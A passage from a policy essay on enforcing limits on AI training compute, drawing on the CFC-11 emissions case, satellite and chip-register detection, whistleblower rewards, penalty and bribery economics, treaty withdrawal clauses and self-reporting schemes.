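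Hawaii was too far away for measurements there to identify the region more exactly. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which often receive air from China. When a plume of polluted air arrived, they used wind records to work out where it had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was roughly half of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no stations nearby.

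### China's response and the fall in emissions

Air samples could trace the gas to a province but not to a factory, so investigators had to find the companies on the ground. A month after the first paper, UN Environment (2018) noted that investigations by *The New York Times* and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, pointed to eight factories in China. Undercover EIA investigators eventually found 18 companies in ten provinces using the gas.

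*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) gives a plausible reason why some foam makers in China secretly went back to CFC-11, a banned gas. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and began to phase out a legal substitute for CFC-11 in 2013, and the substitute became more expensive.

China's system of quotas and registration did not catch the renewed use of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make foam. Regulators closely supervised about 50 chemical producers, but the foam industry consisted of many small firms. The CFC-11 was also mixed into other foam ingredients, and inspectors had neither the equipment nor a procedure to test for it because they did not expect anyone to use it again. A compute regulator could miss undeclared data centres in the same way if it watched only the large developers and cloud companies.

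Chinese delegates at first denounced EIA's "baseless accusations". But between August and October 2018, the authorities inspected 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in products from ten of them. They also found two production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the gas. China admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak", ran a second campaign in 2019 with portable detectors, and opened a hotline with rewards for tips.

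CFC-11 emissions then fell quickly. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks, put the 2019 total at 52,000 tonnes, about 17,000 below the average for 2014 to 2018. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the drop. The low level seems to have lasted, because *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (2026) found that emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make along with CFC-11, kept falling.

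It is less certain how much of this was due to the inspections. Cooling Post, a trade news site, reported ministry figures of 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production from 2010 to 2018 and about 84 tonnes destroyed. The amount destroyed was around 1% of eastern China's annual excess emissions. Measurements of related gases suggest that production began to decline in 2017 or 2018, so some producers may have stopped before the scandal became public. Publicity and fear of inspection probably stopped others whom the authorities never found.

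The case is encouraging, but detection was slow. About five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication, long enough for an AI developer to train many models. Detection also doesn't guarantee a remedy. Emissions of another gas, HFC-23, were five times the reported amount in 2023, with 40% coming from eastern China, according to EHN's *China's chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

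### Whether computing leaves a comparable trace

Air sampling worked without the producers' cooperation because they could not stop the gas from crossing the sea to Korea and Japan. CFC-11 also stays in the air for more than fifty years, so it reaches every station in the world, and even a fairly small extra source eventually shows up in the total. Because legal production was zero, any emissions beyond what old foam could explain were suspicious.

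Computing leaves no equivalent of uranium dust for inspectors to find after the disks have been wiped. A data centre gives off heat, but this disperses quickly and is no different from the heat of a hospital. The distinctive data traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Thousands of data centres are also legal, so detecting one does not establish a violation.

The best trace of an undeclared data centre is the chips inside it. The few manufacturers of advanced chips know how many they have made, so the hard part for a regulator is finding out where the chips are.

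### The chips without a known owner

The public count by Epoch AI gives an idea of how many chips a regulator would have to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten break it down as follows:

| Frontier AI chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Total worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Owner known | 15.7 million |
| In China, owner not identified | 1.1 million |
| Elsewhere, with small or unknown owners | 3.4 million |

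It is possible to know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed only about 15% of the chips, or 3 million, though it looked only for large sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a government with the power to demand sales records could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, though this is a rough guess. If a million chips as fast as H100s were in one place, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. The untraced chips are almost certainly scattered among many owners, most of whom are hiding nothing, but the count alone cannot prove this.

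### What size of site satellites can find

Investigators looking for the missing chips can search for the buildings that hold them. The most useful clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs an array of cooling towers or large water chillers, yet it fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower at all, so a whole array beside a small building looks odd. Smaller data centres lose this distinguishing feature:

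| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers | Other large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of shops and offices |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

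The figure of 10,000 rests on a single study, by Joshua Clymer in 2025, which tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. In the sample, the software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The study therefore provides very little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The hit rate also doesn't show how many ordinary factories the software would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one study, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

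Electricity records can expose a building that uses the same large amount of power day and night. They will not reveal one that generates its own power, and a hostile government will not hand the records over. Since 2024 the European Union has required most data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use, which gives its regulators a list to start from. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors might confirm that an underground site exists, but they have to be close to it, so they are of little use until someone suspects a particular location.

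### A lower limit and the number of sites to search

A lower limit covers more dangerous training runs, but it also makes smaller sites matter. With chips running at 40% of full speed, the number needed to reach a limit within a year is:

chips = limit in FLOP ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds)

Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year takes about 80,000 H100s, 10^26 takes 8,000, 10^25 takes 800, and 10^24 takes 80. Running 800 H100s takes about as much power as a large hotel uses, and 80 fit into a shipping container.

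The number of places to check rises steeply as the search extends to smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, probably an undercount, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. A search would also have to consider other buildings, because a secret 100-kilowatt site could be in any of the millions of commercial buildings that use as much power.

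Satellites could therefore help to enforce the ban that Miotti and Aguirre propose on runs above 10^27 FLOP, at least against a violator who is not very good at hiding. They would hardly help to enforce the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would have to depend on chip records and informants. The lower limit may still be justified, because someone who believes that a run of 10^25 FLOP could be catastrophic gains little from a limit of 10^27, however well it is enforced.

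Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search would be needed mainly at the start, because a complete register of new chips would stop the hidden stock from growing. A government that may want a low limit in five years has good reason to begin registering chips now.

### Countermeasures against divided runs

A developer might also split a training run among many sites that are each too small to need registration. The treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI forbids this, but MIRI later decided that the original registration rule made the ban too hard to enforce.

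MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes requiring owners to register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing speed is below the existing registration limit. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret run and require five times as many sites, making the operation easier to discover. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger scales. The memory limit would also affect some honest owners, because an ordinary server with eight of AMD's MI325X chips is below the existing speed limit but has about 2,000 gigabytes of memory.

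**Chip tracking.** MIRI's treaty would have governments locate nearly all existing AI chips at the outset and move them to monitored sites, leaving few for a secret network. Resale is the weak point because a register that records only the first buyer soon goes out of date. European refrigerant quotas had this problem. EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports that a survey of car repair shops in the German state of Hessen found that about a quarter of one common refrigerant was illegal. About 68% of respondents did not know whether their gas came under a quota. Since 2021, Germany has required every seller in the chain to document that the gas comes under a quota. Sellers of used AI servers could pass on registration papers in the same way.

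**Financial records.** Thousands of chips cost many millions of dollars, and somebody has to borrow, transfer and account for the money. Investigators have used financial records against refrigerant smugglers since the 1990s. EIA cites a $22 million tax fraud case in the United States in 1996 and Romania's prosecution of two companies in March 2025 over about €2 million in damages. These records would be less useful against a government, which can pay from a secret budget.

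MIRI's proposal would also let the United States and China demand inspections of suspected sites, and evidence from one site might lead inspectors to the others. But the proposal relies heavily on informants. MIRI estimates that splitting up a training run would require tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each one, and some of them would probably disclose what they saw.

### What rewards and protection achieve

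Evidence from other fields suggests that employees reveal hidden wrongdoing, and are more likely to do so when paid. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission.

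In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who reveals false bills can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The industries differ in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities after exposing the fraud.

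The SEC has had its own reward programme since 2011. It pays 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, and by 2024 it had paid out over $2 billion. Rewards also attract useless tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people. A chip register would help investigators sort tips about compute, since they could quickly check whether a reported site was on it and order a satellite photograph if it was not.

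Ships are perhaps the closest parallel to hidden data centres, because both are run by small crews out of inspectors' sight. When a ship illegally dumps oil, American law lets a court give an informant up to half of the fine. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* reported a pipe that let oily waste bypass the ship's treatment equipment. The company agreed in 2016 to pay $40 million, and the engineer received about $1 million.

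All these rewards depend on a court that can collect a fine. If a government runs the hidden site, there is no fine to share, and the informant risks much more than a job. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. MIRI's treaty includes incentives and safe harbour for people who report secret projects. To persuade an engineer in an authoritarian state, these would have to include asylum for the engineer's whole family and money from a fund that the members had paid into beforehand.

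### Whistleblowers in current AI laws

Existing AI laws protect some whistleblowers but do not pay them. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. An electrician who wired a secret data hall would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

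The European Union's protection is broader. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and job applicants. The European Commission has also offered an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would give federal protection to people who report AI security flaws or violations.

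A licensing law would need to extend whistleblower protection to everyone who builds, supplies or maintains a data centre, since a secret site may employ no safety staff. It would also need to make hiding chips an offence. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires owners to register their chips, so a technician who found an undeclared cluster today might have no breach to report.

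## Setting penalties that are applied

Discovering breaches deters people only if a penalty usually follows and outweighs what the offender gained. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) gave economists the standard model for calculating this, in which people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by obeying it.

### When breaking a quota pays

If p is the chance that an offender ends up paying the penalty, then on average:

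result of a breach = gain − p × penalty

A company that cares only about its average outcome will obey if the penalty exceeds the gain from violating the quota divided by the probability of being caught and punished. If an illegal training run would earn a company $500 million and the regulator would catch and punish one such run in four, the penalty must be more than $2 billion.

| Chance of paying the penalty | Penalty that cancels a $500 million gain |
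|---|---|
| 90% | $556 million |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion |
| 5% | $10 billion |

Polinsky and Shavell (2005) separate the chance of detection from the chance that a fine follows in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. If inspectors detect a quarter of illegal runs but only half of those cases end in a fine, the company has a one-in-eight chance of paying, so the fine must be $4 billion for the expected fine to be $500 million. A delayed fine deters less, so if the company pays five years later and could have earned 10% a year on the money, the fine must rise to about $6.4 billion.

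In this formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker noted, however, that people with experience of the courts tend to think certainty matters more than severity. Certainty also has a practical advantage for compute, because a fine cannot take more than the offender owns. A start-up with $50 million cannot pay a $2 billion fine. Polinsky and Shavell would make the parent company pay what a subsidiary cannot, which would help if a large developer had set up the start-up to take the risk.

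Their own formula divides the harm, not the gain, by the chance of punishment. An offender who gains more than the harm it causes may then break the rule and pay the fine. That is sensible for minor pollution but makes little sense for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. A fine can at most make training such a model unprofitable, so the regulator also needs the power to stop the training.

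### Maximum fines under current AI laws

No current AI law fines a company for using too much compute, but existing laws' maximum fines for other violations show how large a penalty legislatures have been willing to threaten so far.

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
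| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If a company has a one-in-four chance of being punished, a $1 million fine costs it $250,000 on average. At $1 million per violation, a California prosecutor would have to prove 2,000 violations to reach $2 billion. New York's legislature passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million in negotiations with the governor. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Fines of this size may be enough to get a company to file a report, but a licensing law with the same fines would be cheap to break.

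The European fine reaches $2 billion for a company with annual revenue of about $67 billion, but only $300 million for one with $10 billion, although the smaller company might gain just as much from an illegal training run. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost the company more than the fine.

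A licensing law could instead tie the maximum fine to the offender's gain. American criminal law allows fines of up to twice the gain, but that would be too low here. At a one-in-four chance of punishment, the fine has to be at least four times the gain to deter violations.

### Bribing the enforcer

A $2 billion penalty also gives a company a reason to bribe the inspector who catches it. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) shows that any bribe smaller than the fine leaves both the offender and the inspector better off, and that the bribe rises with the fine. If the two split the benefit equally, the company pays the inspector $1 billion. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the illegal run then costs the company $250 million on average, which is less than the $500 million gain, so the run is profitable again.

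In the paper's numerical example, the fine is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 11%. With honest inspectors, this deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 by breaking the law. When inspectors take bribes and also extort money from innocent people by threatening to frame them, that threshold falls to $539. Extortion weakens deterrence because people who obey the law may have to pay anyway.

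Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that a dishonest one has a good job to lose. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, gives the extra pay needed as:

extra pay = bribe × (1 − p) ÷ p

To offset a $10 million bribe, an inspector's extra pay must be $10 million if the chance of catching a corrupt inspector is 50%, about $1.1 million if it is 90%, and about $100,000 if it is 99%. No government will pay inspectors millions, so a compute regulator would have to rely mainly on catching the corrupt ones, for example by having a second team repeat some inspections.

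High pay also makes the job worth competing for. Becker and Stigler would therefore charge inspectors for the post. Their overall pay would then be ordinary, but they would still have a lot to lose if dismissed. But Olken notes that the government would be tempted to dismiss honest inspectors and resell their posts. An independent trustee could hold the money and return it when an inspector leaves with a clean record.

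Becker and Stigler also proposed letting private firms catch offenders and keep the fines. Landes and Posner argue in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974) that this would produce too much enforcement. A legislature may set a high fine so that it can spend less on detection, but the same fine would encourage private firms to spend more. Polinsky and Shavell point out that rewards for reporting violations also give inspectors a reason to frame innocent companies.

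The evidence suggests that higher pay reduces corruption only alongside monitoring. In *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) studied public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where purchasing officers had been overpaying for basic supplies. When the city began a crackdown in 1996, prices fell by 15% over nine months, then rose to about 10% below their original level. During the most intense monitoring, all officers behaved, and the better-paid ones got no lower prices than the others. When monitoring later eased, hospitals that paid their purchasing officers better got lower prices. U4's *Pay for honesty* concludes that higher pay does little where officials go unpunished, and works best when combined with audits and prosecution.

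Catching people also has limited effect if they aren't punished. In Olken's experiment in Indonesia, the government told some villages that auditors would certainly inspect their road projects, while others faced the usual 4% chance. Certain inspection cut missing spending substantially, but 19% of the money still disappeared, compared with about 28% in the other villages. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, mostly missing paperwork, which was poor evidence for a prosecution. A compute regulator could avoid this problem by making failure to keep usage records an offence with its own penalty.

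### Penalties for excess sulphur, fish and oil

The American sulphur market had one of the simplest penalties. A power company that emitted more than its allowances covered owed $2,000 for each excess ton, a sum that rose with inflation. The law required payment without any demand from the regulator. The company also lost the same number of tons from the following year's allowances, so it could not escape the cap by paying the penalty.

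In the 1990s an allowance usually cost between $70 and $200, so the penalty was at least ten times the price of complying. By late 2005 allowances had risen to about $1,600 and the penalty to about $3,000. Compliance stayed close to 100% throughout, and a penalty of about twice the price was still enough because the chimney meters made detection almost certain.

Fisheries regulators have also taken back quota, though after much longer delays. In 2006 a review compared the southern bluefin tuna on sale in Japanese markets with the catches Japan had reported, and concluded that boats had been exceeding the quota for about twenty years. Japan disputed the scale but accepted a cut from 6,065 tonnes a year to 3,000 for 2007 to 2011. The international commission that manages the stock decides by consensus, so the cut needed Japan's agreement, and the evidence from its own fish markets made refusal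 awkward. The cut took back only about 15,000 tonnes in total, while an Australian official had put the total excess at 178,000.

In Scotland, skippers and fish processors landed about £63 million worth of undeclared mackerel and herring between 2002 and 2005. In 2012 a court fined 17 skippers and three companies nearly £1 million in total. Courts also confiscated several million pounds, but the fines and confiscations together were a small fraction of what the fish had sold for. From 2007, the European Union also deducted the excess catch from British quotas over several years, which affected the whole fleet, including boats that had reported honestly.

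The EU later adopted a scale for such deductions. A country that exceeds a quota by less than 5% generally loses the same amount from a later quota. The deduction rises in steps to twice the excess for a country that overfishes by more than 50%, and repeat offenders lose more.

OPEC had no comparable penalty for breaking its oil quotas. The political scientist Jeff Colgan calculated that its members together produced more than their combined quota 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. Saudi Arabia retaliated against overproducers in 1985 by raising its own output, but the price collapse hurt every exporter, including Saudi Arabia. Since 2020, OPEC and its partners have asked overproducers to make up the excess with later cuts. Iraq and Kazakhstan, among others, have repeatedly fallen behind on these cuts and have generally faced only criticism.

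### Automatic charges and discretionary sanctions

The sulphur charge was automatic, so there was no official to bribe or lobby at the stage of deciding whether to punish. Penalties for exceeding a compute quota could work the same way. In the earlier example, permission to run one chip for a year was worth $15,000. If the charge were ten times that, a company that ran 10,000 excess chips for a year would gain $150 million and pay $1.5 billion. It would also lose 10,000 chip-years from its next quota.

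An automatic charge works for an excess that the regulator can measure, but not for forged records or a secret site, where someone has to establish what happened and who knew. Petrie and colleagues make a similar distinction for rules built into chips. Such rules would normally be the same for every owner, making it hard for whoever sets them to single out one company. But the researchers consider discretionary powers useful against misconduct that a chip cannot observe, such as breaking a regulation elsewhere.

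A single automatic charge could also encourage larger breaches. Stigler (1974) observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a thief facing the same punishment for stealing $5 or $5,000 may as well take the $5,000, and wrote that "marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence." If the charge is $2 billion for any run above 10^25 FLOP, it gives a company that has already crossed that line no reason to stop before 10^26. Charging for each operation above the limit avoids this.

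If a cap is meant to prevent dangerous models, taking back next year's compute is not enough, because the company still has the model. The regulator should be able to order the company to delete it, which would also remove most of the gain from breaking the cap. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. Compliance is hard to verify, though, because a copy of a model fits on a few disks.

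### Companies too important to punish

Officials with discretion over penalties may spare a company the economy depends on. In 2002 a criminal conviction finished off the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 American employees. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors became more cautious with large firms. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted failing to stop drug cartels from laundering money through it. It paid $1.9 billion and avoided prosecution. The following year Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that some banks were so large that charging them might damage the economy.

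A frontier AI developer could be even harder to punish. Hospitals and banks may depend on its models, the armed forces may use them, and the government may see the company as its best chance of staying ahead of a rival. The company will know this when it decides whether to obey.

Cutting off the chip supply can also be too drastic a penalty to keep in place, as the American case against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE because it had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE stopped its main operations. President Trump then intervened, saying that too many Chinese jobs were at stake. By July ZTE was buying American parts again, having agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board.

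A narrower suspension is more likely to last. The regulator could forbid a company to start new large training runs for three months but let it keep serving customers, including hospitals, with its existing models. If a new model would bring in $6 billion of profit a year, the delay would cost the company about $1.5 billion. Cloud companies could help enforce the suspension, since Ansari rates their power to cut off customers as usable now. Ansari also describes a chip that slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires, so a training run that normally takes a month would take about eight years.

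The regulator could also withhold future chips and leave the existing ones alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in a regulatory scheme. A developer that lost access would gradually fall behind its competitors, but its customers would notice little at first.

Prison sentences matter because an executive can approve an illegal run, collect a bonus and leave the shareholders to pay the fine. Polinsky and Shavell argue for personal criminal liability where a company's own discipline, such as pay cuts or dismissal, is too weak to control its staff. It is hard to prove what a senior executive knew. American accounting law addresses this by requiring chief executives to certify their company's financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. A compute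 law could require them to certify the yearly usage figures in the same way.

### Breaches by governments

These penalties are of little use if a government orders the illegal run itself. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cover the technical side of enforcement, treat completely shutting down a data centre and halting chip production as last resorts. They do not say which institution would punish a violator.

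Scher and colleagues propose a council initially made up of the United States and China. Members would respond to a breach first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the offending project by other means. This might work against a smaller country, but if the United States or China were the violator, it would be judging its own case and the other would have to act alone. Nuclear enforcement has a similar weakness, because the IAEA reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

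Separating fact-finding from the response would help. A technical body could publish inspectors' findings without a vote, and the treaty could specify in advance what follows, such as a halt to chip deliveries. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach also allows the other parties to suspend the treaty, and sometimes allows a single country to suspend it for itself. But suspending a compute cap would allow more of the large training runs it was meant to prevent.

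In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that no member can switch off another's data centres. In that case, the main consequence of a breach is a damaged reputation. Reputation matters most to a country that still gains from trading with the others. Finke considers it uncertain whether those gains would continue once some countries had advanced AI. A government that expected a decisive advantage from a more powerful model might accept the damage to its reputation.

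The time available to respond also depends on how many chips the violator has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place could let a country break out quickly. Without those chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so people could continue using existing AI.

### How withdrawal clauses affect compliance

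A government may also leave the agreement legally. Finke examined eight arms and environmental agreements, including these five:

| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the limits ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006 |
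| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody has left, but Russia later admitted Soviet violations |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year | The United States has left twice |

A limit is easier to abandon if members can easily leave the treaty, but a treaty with no exit may attract fewer members and tempt a government that has changed its mind to cheat in secret. A right to leave does not prevent secret cheating, however. The Soviet Union could have withdrawn from the treaty banning germ weapons at three months' notice, but it stayed and secretly violated the ban, presumably so that other members would keep their promises.

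Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax the limit. A country could leave earlier only because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider was ready. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

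Four months' notice is short if the departing country already has the chips. With 100,000 H100s, it could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues about seven hours after its notice expired. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring that chips bought under the agreement remain under inspection after the buyer leaves. The most practical way for other members to enforce this is probably to stop selling the country new chips and spare parts on the day it gives notice.

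### Honest errors and self-reporting

The drawback of heavy penalties is that companies will hide their mistakes. Singer and colleagues explain that California's approach depends on developers disclosing evidence that the government then verifies. A company that expects a $2 billion fine for accidentally exceeding its quota will consult its lawyers before it tells the regulator anything, and its engineers may learn not to write things down.

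Mistaken punishment also weakens deterrence, because obeying the law no longer protects a company. Polinsky and Shavell multiply the expected fine by:

1 − chance of clearing a guilty company − chance of convicting an innocent one

If investigators clear 20% of the guilty companies they examine and convict 10% of the innocent ones, the expected fine falls by 30%. The fine in the original example would have to rise from $2 billion to almost $2.9 billion, which would do more harm to each company wrongly convicted. Cautious companies would also stay well below the limit to allow for errors in measurement. That may be acceptable for a safety cap, but if the quota is meant only to share out compute, some of it would be wasted.

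Lower fines for companies that report themselves would remove much of the problem. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offender faces a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, or $100 on average. If the fine for confessing is $99, the offender confesses, and the law deters almost as well as before. In the compute example, a company that has made an illegal run faces an average fine of $500 million if it stays silent. The regulator could charge $490 million for a prompt confession and order the company to delete the model. Confessing would then be cheaper than staying silent, but no company could profit by planning to break the rule and confess afterwards.

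Confession also bypasses a corrupt inspector, since the company deals directly with the authority. Burlando and Motta extend the theory of self-reporting to law officers who take bribes. The penalty discount for confessing has to end once an investigation begins, or companies would wait to see whether they were investigated before confessing.

For honest mistakes, the fine should be much lower still. American aviation has a scheme of this kind, in which pilots who report an accidental violation to NASA within ten days usually escape a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. A compute law could combine this principle with the charges above:

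| Breach | Response |
|---|---|
| Small excess within the accepted measurement error, promptly reported | Deduct the excess from the next quota |
| Deliberate excess, reported before an investigation | Deduction, deletion of the model, and a fine just below the average cost of staying silent |
| Excess that inspectors discover | Larger deduction and the full automatic charge |
| False records or hidden chips | Full charge, suspension of new training, and prosecution of those responsible |

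Companies will sometimes exceed their quota deliberately and call it a measurement error. The regulator can limit this by allowing each company only one or two such errors in several years, and by checking whether the errors always favour the company.
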